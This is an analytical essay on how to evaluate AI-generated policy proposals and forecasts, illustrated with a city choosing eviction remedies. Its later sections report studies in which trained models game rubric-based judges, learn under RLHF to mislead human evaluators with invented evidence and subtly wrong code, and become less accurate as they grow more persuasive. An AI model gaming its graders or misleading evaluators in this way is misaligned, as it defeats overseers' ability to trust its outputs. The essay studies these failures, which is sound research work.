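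The missing results also make it hard to tell whether a model knows more than the officials it advises. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) considers a decision maker and an adviser who repeatedly choose among options, while an outside observer sees only the results of the decision maker's choices. Both are assumed to care only about being judged the better informed, which Babichenko acknowledges is extreme. If they choose at the same time, the observer can eventually identify who is better informed, using a score based on whether their choices match and how well the decision maker's choice turns out.

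But that score can lead to bad decisions. If everyone knows that one option yields 9 and the other 1, a decision maker who only wants to win the test will choose the better option one time in ten. Babichenko proves that with two options, no test of this type can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half of the achievable benefit, which is no better than the guarantee from tossing a coin. If one side sees the other's choice first, no such test works in general. A city that wanted to compare its officials with a model would therefore have to withhold the model's advice until the officials had decided, so they couldn't use it to make the decision.

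### What adopting a remedy reveals about the city

Conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of what will happen if the city adopts a particular remedy, are useful because an unconditional forecast can affect the council's decision. A forecast of 1,800 evictions might alarm the council into adopting A, and the forecast would then be wrong if A reduced evictions. Forecasts of 1,800 without A and 1,600 with it can both be correct whatever the council does.

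Even an honest conditional forecast may not give the effect of the remedy, however, because a city that adopts B may have a different budget or different politics from one that doesn't. Suppose good and bad budget years are equally likely, forecasters don't know which is coming, and the city is more likely to pay for lawyers in a good one:

| Budget year | Chance the city adopts B | Evictions without B | Evictions with B |
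|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 1,400 | 1,350 |
| Bad | 20% | 1,800 | 1,750 |

B prevents 50 evictions in either kind of year. But if the city adopts B, there is an 80% chance that the year is good, so the correct conditional forecast is 0.8 × 1,350 + 0.2 × 1,750 = 1,430. If the city doesn't adopt B, the correct forecast is 1,720. Subtracting one from the other would suggest that B prevents 290 evictions. If the two chances were swapped, so that the city adopted B mainly in bad years, B would seem to cause 190 evictions. The forecasters are right in both cases, and a proper scoring rule would reward these forecasts.

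Several writers have raised this objection to futarchy, Hanson's proposal to choose policies by betting on their results. An early post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, gives an example in which a society governed this way makes the wrong decision. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight argues that conditional markets share the problems of observational studies unless they are carefully designed. Dynomight's later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, says that a 90% chance of A when you observe B "doesn't mean anything about the chances of A if you do B". That is too strong, since the two probabilities will be close when the decision is mostly due to chance, but the eviction figures show how much they can differ.

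In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson says that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. In the example, if a lottery decided whether the city adopted B, a good year would be as likely with B as without it. The forecasts would be 1,550 with B and 1,600 without it, and the difference of 50 would be B's true effect. The lottery that discourages lying would therefore also solve this problem. The city wouldn't need to use it for every decision, provided that forecasters made their forecasts conditional on the lottery's result and the city cancelled them whenever officials chose for themselves.

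The gap also closes if the forecasters know everything that influences both the decision and the outcome. If the city published its budget first, forecasters in a good year would say 1,350 with B and 1,400 without it. Boeken and colleagues mostly assume that nothing else influences both the action and the outcome, but they extend their results to cases where the forecaster can observe the other influences. In practice, officials often know things that forecasters don't. For instance, they might adopt grants because the grant office has just hired more staff.

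How serious the flaw is probably depends on the decision. An agency that makes hundreds of small choices a year can make a few of them at random. A city choosing its housing policy for the next decade probably can't choose at random, so it should treat the difference between two conditional forecasts as weak evidence of an effect. Forecasts of randomised trials, like those in Vivalt's study, avoid the problem because researchers assign the remedy at random.

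### Running the same world with and without a change

In a simulation, an evaluator can run events from the same point with and without a change and compare the results. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight. Forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60 and answer questions about later turns, such as how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240. The researchers then score the forecasts against what happens in the rest of the game.

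For two pilot experiments, the researchers copied the saved game at turn 60, changed one thing and let the copy continue. They either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. In an ordinary game, civilisations that become republics may already be more advanced, so their later success wouldn't show what the change of government did. Because the researchers made the change themselves, they could separate the effect of a republic from whatever usually leads to one.

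Nine language models gave forecasts before and after being told about the change. For every model, the second forecast was on average closer to what happened in the altered game. The gains were between 0.029 and 0.057 for the republic and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold.

A check on one model complicates this result. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on its original forecasts and 0.165 when the researchers added a conditional phrase that changed nothing. When they told it about the switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responded to the change and not just to the wording. That seems right, but the response apparently made its forecasts much worse. They don't explain how this fits with the positive gains. They may have scored the original forecasts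 against the unaltered game here and against the altered one when calculating the gains.

The pilots also score forecasts of what happens in the altered game, not forecasts of the alteration's effect. Evaluators could instead score the predicted difference between the altered and unaltered games, preferably after running each many times, because luck also makes a single pair of runs differ. Lee and colleagues suggest repeated runs as a future extension and describe the current pilots as demonstrations.

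It is unclear how well skill at Freeciv predicts skill at housing policy. Models' rankings on the benchmark's ordinary yes-or-no questions correlated at 0.43 with their rankings on real-world questions, but those questions don't involve interventions. A simulated city with tenants and courts would test whether a model can predict the assumptions of the city's programmers, as in the Barcelona homelessness simulation, even though it would look more relevant than Freeciv.

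### When the result comes late or never

Some forecasts concern results that are years away. The city can score part of such a forecast early by asking about a nearer outcome, such as how many tenants receive a grant before their hearing. It can also score early forecasts against later ones from people who have seen more evidence. Both methods are substitutes for scoring against the actual result, and neither works for a question that can never be answered, such as how many evictions B would have prevented if the city had adopted it.

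Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. The organiser puts skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and scores each person by how close they come to the other group's median. Suppose the second group estimates that B would have prevented 120, 150, 180, 220 and 260 evictions. The median is 180, so a member of the first group who says 190 is off by 10 and one who says 60 is off by 120.

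The method assumes that forecasters use their own best estimate as their best guess of the other group's median. This is reasonable if they believe the others are competent, have similar information and are also trying to get the answer right. If the groups can communicate or have an obvious round number to settle on, forecasters can score well without thinking about evictions.

Scoring forecasters on how closely they match the other group's estimates works badly when one person knows something important. Suppose both groups estimate that remedy A would prevent about 200 evictions a year, but one forecaster knows about an eight-week payment delay and thinks the figure is 30. That forecaster's best strategy is to say 200, since the other group doesn't know about the delay. The groups would agree almost perfectly but, if 30 is correct, be wrong by 170, and the scoring would have discouraged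 the only informed person from speaking up. The organiser should therefore have forecasters share facts before they give their estimates.

The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, takes another approach. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The score for an answer is

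ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 100 housing experts say whether A or B would prevent more evictions, and for simplicity all of them predict that 20% will choose B. In fact 40% do. Those who chose B score ln(0.40/0.20), or 0.69, and those who chose A score ln(0.60/0.80), or −0.29. A second part of the score, which is highest when a person's predicted shares match the actual ones, rewards careful predictions.

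This can encourage honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An expert who favours B will usually expect B to be more popular than the other experts predict, and so expects an honest answer to score well. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and update them correctly. It also assumes that members who hold the same opinion draw the same conclusions about others. These assumptions are a poor fit for a panel of ten experts from rival schools of thought.

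Even when the assumptions hold, the method only gives people a reason to say what they believe, so the experts who chose B would score 0.69 whether B prevented 300 evictions or none. An answer can be surprisingly common because many people made the same mistake, for instance if 40 of the experts read the same flawed study. This risk is greater when the forecasters are language models, since models from different companies often share errors.

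Peer scoring also fails if people can influence the answers that determine their score. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) examines this problem for open-ended advice, where one language model might read the advice, act on it and decide how much to pay for it. Della Penna argues that advice should influence the decision but not the answers used to grade it, so each adviser's grade should come from other people's reports, later audits or measured outcomes.

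The paper also calculates how much the incentive for honesty can weaken if this separation is imperfect and an adviser's own report can influence the grade. Suppose the grade can change the adviser's pay by at most $100, and the report can shift the probabilities of the possible grades by up to five percentage points. The expected advantage of honesty then shrinks by up to 2 × $100 × 0.05, or $10. Higher pay can outweigh an adviser's outside interest in the decision, such as a law firm's interest in B, but it doesn't fix this problem, because it raises the rewards for honesty and for influencing the grade by the same proportion.

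Random audits reduce the problem in proportion to how often they happen. The city could ask forecasters 50 questions about remedies and announce that it will settle five, chosen at random, with real studies whose results would count for much more than the peer scores. Forecasters wouldn't know which five, so the one who knew about the payment delay would have a reason to say 30.

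## Carrying out the proposals and measuring what happens

The most direct way to grade a proposal is to carry it out and measure the result. But if remedy A (rent grants) prevents only 30 evictions because the grant office lost half the applications, the result reflects the office's performance more than the quality of the proposal. A trial therefore has to separate the quality of a proposal from how well it was carried out.

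### Designing a trial of proposals

Suppose the city wants to know whether its housing staff or a model proposes better remedies. It collects ten from each and has a different team pilot each remedy for six months. The city should assign remedies to teams at random, because if the teams could choose, the strongest ones might all pick the staff's remedies. It should also hide who wrote each remedy from the teams and from anyone who judges the results, because a team that distrusts AI may not try as hard on a model's remedy. Tenants will know that they got a grant, but they don't need to know who suggested it.

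The teams carrying out the proposals will want to change them. If a team replaces a bad plan with a good one of its own, the bad plan will get credit for the results. But banning all changes would let a remedy fail because of a minor error, such as a wrong phone number. A reasonable compromise is to let teams change details, such as the application form, but not the main action, and to have them log every change.

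All the pilots also need the same outcome measure, fixed in advance. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) recommends a measure that the partner organisation can record for every participant, including those who drop out. This is possible for gym visits but not for step counts, because people have to keep synchronising a pedometer and the less motivated ones stop. For the same reason, the city should use court records rather than a survey of tenants.

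A remedy can also affect people who don't receive it. If landlords respond to grants by filing sooner against everyone, comparing tenants with and without grants will miss the harm. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a study of a medical chatbot, used a design that can detect such effects. The researchers randomly chose 117 of 179 physicians, then gave a random half of their patients access to the chatbot. No patients of the other 62 physicians had access, so their visits serve as a baseline without the chatbot. The city could likewise randomly choose districts for the grants, then randomly choose tenants within those districts to receive them.

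Finally, the city needs enough proposals. If it tests one remedy from the model and one from its staff on 4,000 tenants, it may learn which remedy works better, but not whether the model usually proposes better ones. The sample size for that question is the number of remedies, which makes these trials expensive.

### Research ideas before and after execution

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, ran a trial much like this with ideas for research on language models. They started with ideas that expert reviewers had already rated, some from human experts and some from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. They recruited 43 researchers, asked which topics each preferred, and assigned each a random idea from those topics. Of the assigned ideas, 24 came from the model and 19 from humans. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments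 and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished work on a form much like the one used for the original ratings.

Several checks suggest that the trial tested the ideas rather than the people carrying them out. The researchers logged about three changes per idea in both groups, and Si and colleagues allowed only changes that kept the core method. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.4 and 6.5 out of 10) and for code quality. Researchers with the model's ideas worked fewer hours (94 on average, against 113), but they knew their topics slightly better. One project ended early because the idea was too vague to carry out, and leaving it out makes whichever group it came from look slightly better than it should.

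The table shows the average effectiveness scores out of 10. Before execution, reviewers rated how well they expected the idea to work, and afterwards how well it had done against established methods. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups didn't really differ. (Differences are calculated before rounding.)

| Effectiveness | Model's ideas | Human ideas | Difference | p-value |
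|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected, before execution | 6.00 | 4.83 | +1.17 | 0.001 |
| Rated after execution | 4.13 | 4.78 | −0.66 | 0.27 |
| Change | −1.88 | −0.05 | −1.83 | 0.003 |

The model's ideas clearly lost their lead, but the trial doesn't show that they ended up worse. The difference in the bottom row adds the lead they lost (1.17) to the deficit they ended with (0.66), so it is nearly three times the final difference. The final difference is small compared with how much the ideas varied, and there were only 43 ideas. The p-value implies that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 points in favour of the human ideas to about 0.4 in favour of the model's.

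Si and colleagues explain the contrast differently, arguing that subtracting an idea's first score from its last removes the variation in quality between ideas. This helps only if ideas that start high also tend to end high. When scores are about equally spread before and after, the variance of the change is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the final score, where r is the correlation between the two scores. Subtracting therefore reduces the noise only if r is above 0.5. For effectiveness, r was 0.17 for the model's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones, so subtracting probably added noise, and the change is significant because it is so large. Almost two-thirds of it is the lead reviewers gave the model's ideas before anyone tried them.

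If each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, the human ideas score significantly higher after execution on effectiveness and overall quality. But each project received four or five reviews, so counting each idea once is safer.

For anyone who grades proposals, the low correlations may be the most important result. How effective experts expected an idea to be barely predicted how they rated it after someone had tried it. With only 24 ideas from the model, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.5, and any noise in the ratings would make the measured correlation lower than the true one.

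The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had mentioned before. Six of the model's ideas, and none of the human ones, included human evaluations that the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. A plan to have native speakers rate the output was a major reason one of these ideas had scored well for excitement, and a later reviewer criticised the project for lacking human evaluation. (A plan to give every tenant facing eviction a personal caseworker might likewise score well and then lose the caseworkers to save money.) But leaving out all six ideas doesn't change the conclusions, so these substitutions explain only a small part of the fall.

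### Later evidence on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this trial with newer models, and ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet are weak evidence of what current models can propose. The finding about reviewers is less likely to be out of date.

The closest later study is Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same faults. The agents completed the engineering without help but gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half the model budget unspent.

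This is good evidence that those agents couldn't yet do this kind of research alone, but it is less useful for judging their ideas. The same agent chose the approach and carried it out, so the grades don't separate the two. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both possible biases and plan to test newer models on more papers.

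Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, tried to separate ideas from execution, using 912 economics papers written by AI and 41 published ones written by people. Models graded each paper's idea and its execution, and Li attributes about 71% of the gap in quality to the ideas. But the models that graded the ideas were trained on which journals had published earlier papers, and all the human papers came from two leading journals. The idea scores are therefore predictions of prestige and can't show which ideas would work.

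### Prescription messages written from earlier results

*Beyond One-shot* (Luo, Agarwal and Gao, 2026) reports a much better result for AI. Its field experiments tested messages asking patients to look at a new prescription, and covered 693,139 patient visits. In the first stage, behavioural experts working with a chatbot wrote 13 versions, which the researchers tested on 444,691 visits. An AI agent then analysed the results and wrote new messages, and the researchers tested 17 of them on 248,448 visits in a second stage. The best one had a click rate of 69.8%, 6.5 percentage points above the baseline.

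*PAME-AI* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the second stage, describes how the agent worked. The agent was built on Claude Sonnet 4. Its four parts checked the data, calculated statistics such as click rates by age, tested hypotheses about what makes people respond, and wrote messages based on the findings. It produced 20 messages, 15 from well-supported findings and five from more speculative ones. The partner organisation rejected three. The other 17 ran alongside three messages from the first stage, including the default.

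In the early data, from 74,908 patients, the best message was "Dr. Kristen Johnson: New Rx info needs quick review". It got 68.8% of patients to click, compared with 61.3% for the default.

The abstract of the 2026 paper gives no margin of error, but we can estimate one. If the visits were independent and split equally among 20 messages, each message had about 12,400 visits, and the 95% interval around 6.5 points runs from about 5.3 to 7.7. The same calculation for the early data gives 5.3 to 9.6. The best of many messages tends to look better than it is, and Duckworth and Milkman recommend adjusting its effect downwards. With samples this large, the adjustment would be small, so chance can't explain the gain.

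The gain is harder to interpret as a comparison between AI and experts, because the agent had the first-stage results when it wrote its messages and the experts did not. Experts with the same results might have improved as much. Luo and colleagues attribute the gain to the data, since leading models without it failed to predict which messages would succeed. A third group of messages, written by experts with the data, would have shown whether experts could match the agent.

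People also helped the agent. The 2026 abstract says that it extracted principles "autonomously", but according to the 2025 report, people reviewed its questions and validated its hypotheses. Finding a good message also depended heavily on the trial. In the early data, the best message had a click rate 28.9% higher than the worst, which puts the worst at about 53%, well below the default. The report names only three new messages that significantly beat the default. Sending out one of the agent's messages without testing it could easily have been worse than changing nothing.

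A more urgent message may get more people to open a link without getting more of them to take their medicine. The 2025 report evaluates only short-term engagement, although the platform also recorded whether patients redeemed their prescriptions, which would have been a better outcome to measure.

### Quick results and slow projects

The two studies are compatible because they tested AI differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed research without seeing how any of its ideas turned out, and its score was the average over 24 of them. The messaging agent could study hundreds of thousands of earlier responses, and its headline result is for the best of 17 attempts. Luo and colleagues measured clicks, which are objective but only a distant proxy for the goal. Reviewers' ratings of a finished project are more subjective but cover more of what makes research good.

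Quick feedback seems to matter even when the subject stays the same. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a model's research ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns a score, which the model uses to propose more ideas. Within ten rounds, it found a training method that raised a small model's accuracy on maths problems to 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the starting method and 68.8% for the best entry from a graduate class. On another task, it cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. GPT-5 did significantly better on that task with feedback than when it generated the same number of ideas without it. But two of the three models soon stopped improving.

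Laboratory work shows a similar pattern. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026), an agent that saw the results of earlier experiments made 53.4% more discoveries than one that relied on its training alone.

Agents may do less well when each experiment takes months. In *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026), agents ran four simulated greenhouses for a year, chose when to try each climate policy, and then recommended one. On 48 sites, three low-cost language models did about as well as a standard grower's setting and clearly worse than Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses past results to choose the next experiment. Applying other methods to the agents' evidence didn't produce significantly better recommendations, so the models had probably started in the wrong place or tried the wrong experiments. Stronger models might do better.

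Some public policies are much like the prescription messages. Court-date reminders, vaccination invitations and the wording of benefit forms reach many people, and officials can vary them from person to person and see a response within weeks. Officials can also measure outcomes that matter more than clicks. *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (2025) describes an experiment that split 6.4 million users between AI-managed and ordinary messages during a tax-filing season and recorded when they filed. An AI that learns from repeated trials should be useful for policies like these, provided the trials measure an outcome the government cares about.

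A new grant office, a court reform or a change to a school curriculum resembles a research project in that the government can try only a few versions, each takes months or years, and the results depend heavily on the people who run it. Experts' first impressions of such proposals deserve less trust than they usually get, and the government may not get a second attempt to learn from.

Many remedies contain both kinds of task. In the eviction example, setting up the grant office is a slow project, but the letter that invites tenants to apply is a message. The city could test 20 versions of the letter on the next few thousand tenants. This would show which version brings in the most applications before tenants' hearings, but not whether grants work better than remedy B (free lawyers). Megastudies like the one on gym visits are similarly biased towards what is easy to vary. As Duckworth and Milkman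 point out, messages and incentives are easier to randomise than laws, and many of the most effective solutions may be impossible to test this way.

### Staged rollouts

Officials may refuse to run a trial that denies half the tenants help. Since a programme rarely starts everywhere on the same day, the city can instead choose at random which districts start first. A city with eight court districts, for example, could start grants in two randomly chosen districts each quarter and compare the districts that have grants with those still waiting. Every district would have grants within a year.

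Alibaba used a simple version of this to test an AI system for customer service. According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a randomly chosen group of workers got the system on 15 August 2024 and everyone else got it on 1 September, which left only 17 days in which to compare the two groups. The city would have the same problem if it hurried, because many of the first tenants' cases would still be open when the last district started.

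Assigning whole districts also makes the result less precise. If the city randomised all 4,000 cases individually, the measured effect on the eviction rate would be uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way. Randomising districts multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases per district and ρ measures how alike the outcomes are within a district. With 500 cases and a ρ of only 0.01, the variance is six times as large, and the uncertainty grows to about 7 points. The city can recover some precision by comparing each district's change with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences.

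That method can give the wrong answer if the effect grows over time. Suppose grants start in East district in the second quarter and in West district in the third. They prevent 5 evictions in a district's first quarter and 15 in its next, as the office learns to pay faster:

| Evictions | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| East (grants from second quarter) | 50 | 45 | 35 |
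| West (grants from third quarter) | 50 | 50 | 45 |

Comparing the districts in the second quarter gives the right answer, because evictions fell by 5 in East and stayed the same in West. But in the third quarter, evictions fell by 5 in West, where grants had just started, and by 10 in East. An analyst who used East as the comparison would wrongly conclude that grants caused 5 evictions in West. Comparing new districts only with those still waiting for grants avoids this error. Economists have recently developed methods for doing this, and the rubric Li used to grade execution takes them into account.

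A staged rollout can also test both remedies. The city could start grants in two districts and free lawyers in two others, leave the remaining four as they are for a year, and then expand whichever did better. With so few districts, the city could detect only a large difference between A and B, but it would still learn more than by adopting A everywhere.

Waiting districts aren't always a fair comparison. Landlords there might delay filing until grants arrive, which would lower evictions for a while and hide part of the grants' effect. The early stages also can't show how the grant office copes at full scale, so the city should keep checking payment times as it expands.

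The ministry could have staged the rollout of the UK probation reform described earlier, starting in a few randomly chosen areas and comparing their reoffending rates with those of the others. The data take two years to arrive, so the other areas would have had to wait at least that long for the reform, which a minister who wants results before an election may not accept. A national tax or an international treaty can't start in a few districts. For those, evaluators have to compare places that adopted the policy with places that didn't, and they can't be sure the policy was the only relevant difference.

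## How persuasive but ineffective proposals win, and what limits it

In minutes, a model can write a hundred proposals for reducing evictions, but a city can pilot only a few, so it usually uses grades to choose among them. If graders respond to how a proposal sounds as well as to what it would do, the proposal with the highest grade will tend to be one that sounds unusually good.

### What happens when a city picks the best-graded proposal

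Suppose a proposal's grade is the sum of its effectiveness and its persuasiveness. Persuasiveness here means everything else that raises the grade, such as fluent writing, a confident tone or a long list of benefits. The two are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of zero. Effectiveness has a standard deviation of 1 and persuasiveness has a standard deviation of 2, so differences in grades mostly reflect persuasiveness.

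The variance of the grade is 1² + 2² = 5, and its standard deviation is √5, or 2.24. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal curve averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning grade averages 2.51 × 2.24, or 5.6. Effectiveness contributes a fifth of the variance and so, on average, a fifth of any particular grade. The winner's expected effectiveness is therefore about 1.1, and the other 4.5 points come from persuasiveness. If the city could grade effectiveness directly, the winner's effectiveness would average 2.5.

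In the eviction example, suppose the average proposal would prevent 100 evictions a year, with a standard deviation of 50. The best-graded proposal would prevent about 156 on average, and the most effective one about 225. Grading still helps, but the city gets less than half of the possible improvement over the average proposal.

Independence may be too generous an assumption. A plan for rent grants that admits the money could arrive after the hearing is less appealing than one that leaves this out, and a city that reads the admission is more likely to fix the problem. If ρ is the correlation between the two parts and s is the standard deviation of persuasiveness, the winner's expected effectiveness is

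m × (1 + ρs) ÷ √(1 + s² + 2ρs)

where m is the expected highest draw, 2.51 for 100 proposals. With s = 2 and ρ = −0.6, the result is −0.31. The winner would prevent about 84 evictions, so the city would do better to choose a proposal at random. This happens whenever ρ is below −1/s, which is −0.5 here.

| Proposals graded | Graded on effectiveness alone | Persuasiveness independent | Correlation of −0.6 |
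|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | −0.19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | −0.31 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | −0.40 |

In the last column, asking for more proposals makes the choice worse.

The 2 and the −0.6 are illustrative values, not measurements, and the formula depends on other assumptions. Real graders may not add the two parts, since some would give a well-written plan with no substance a zero. A hundred proposals from one model probably repeat a few ideas, so the pool is effectively smaller than a hundred. The formula also assumes a normal distribution. If a few proposals are far more persuasive than that distribution predicts, one of them will probably win a large pool, and its effectiveness will be close to average. If a few remedies work far better than the rest, graders will identify them more easily than the table suggests.

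As with the juries of models, adding graders helps little here, because a proposal that persuades one grader will probably persuade the next. Persuasiveness may partly explain why the research ideas described in the last section scored so much lower after execution. A model can also learn to be persuasive if its developers train it on the grades.

### Training a model against a rubric

Reward hacking means raising a proxy score without improving what the score stands for, or while making it worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of it occurs when the score comes from a rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, 19,800 science questions. A judge model scored each answer using a rubric written for that question, and training made higher-scoring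 kinds of answers more likely.

The researchers compared a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked both against a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which was used in the training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited on 300 test questions and calculated the share, by rubric weight, that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For two larger versions of the model, trained on the medical questions under the weak judge, the share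 also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Part of that rise may have come from the model having little left to learn. As real improvements become rarer, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the newly credited criteria, even if the model isn't getting better at causing mistakes. But the model's answers did get worse under the weak judge. Its score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, it kept nearly all of its gain.

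The panel can be wrong too. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with human experts on other answers, the panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, and the strong judge scored 80. So when the panel rejects something the strong judge credited, we can't tell which is right, and the 15–21% probably includes some of the panel's own errors. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine, only four points below the strong one. That gap on ordinary answers became much larger during training, probably because training favours answers the judge overrates.

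The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, a judge passed a proposal that met only part of a criterion. For example, it might pass a proposal on "names the tenants who qualify and says how the city will find them" when the proposal only names the tenants. In the second, a judge credited something the answer never stated. For example, it took the word "emergency" in "emergency grants" to mean that the money would arrive before the hearing. In the third, a judge applied a criterion too loosely, such as by accepting any mention of court dates as a comparison of court dates with payment times. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

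### Why a strong judge can still prefer the worse answer

A better judge applies the rubric more accurately, but this doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained under the strong judge with the original model. The panel's three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model about one point higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

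The researchers then sorted 12,956 criteria by what they reward. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require a judge to check that something is true or that the answer leaves something out. This is understandable because rubric authors can't foresee every error, as the tests with wrong doses showed.

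Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group of criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became 2.8 times as long and made more incorrect claims. These changes happened together, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't retrain the model on a rubric with different weights.

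The eviction rubric has the same bias. Three of its four criteria reward a proposal for stating something. A model trained on the rubric would learn to meet all three in every proposal, whether it recommended grants, lawyers or a leaflet.

The judges without a rubric still had criteria. They were told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which favoured the original model. Judges without rubrics can also disagree with each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) made a similar comparison with another small model, and its two judges preferred the untrained model's medical answers 66% and 94% of the time. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model 1% of the time and the other 90%. Both tended to prefer the trained model in dialogue and writing, so the reversal seems to depend on the subject, and removing the rubric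 doesn't make a judge a reliable measure of quality.

### Misleading a grader and changing an opinion

People, like models, can be persuaded. A text that misleads someone whose job is to decide whether an answer is correct causes a grading error. This is easy to confuse with changing someone's opinion on a question without an agreed answer, which is not a grading error.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the errors people made when grading models' work. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. The researchers applied it to two small models that are now old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

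Training raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. Evaluators also became more likely to approve wrong outputs, by 24 percentage points for the answers and 18 for the programs. The model that wrote answers had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The model that wrote programs had learned to produce code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong.

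The programming result needs careful interpretation because the reward didn't come from human approval. Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators usually ran only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward was a reasonable substitute for human approval, since it correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 and 0.63). The evaluators were 35 freelancers and ten students who worked quickly. Housing experts should be harder to mislead if they have a day to study one proposal, but might not be if they have a hundred to grade.

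In later research, the rubric studies replaced the human evaluators with model judges and again found that scores rose without quality improving, while large experiments on political persuasion kept a human audience but measured people's opinions instead of their mistakes.

The largest of these, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested how well 19 models could change the views of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also had chatbots write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that a separate model predicted would move the person most. Selecting replies for persuasiveness in this way made the open models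 2.3 points more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This is some reason to expect more persuasive proposals to be less effective, but the evidence is indirect because the study compared methods, not proposals, and a completely accurate proposal can still fail to prevent any evictions.

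In the newest comparison of AI with skilled persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI systems also raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did, measured against a control group. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

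The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether participants felt that the persuader had made things up.

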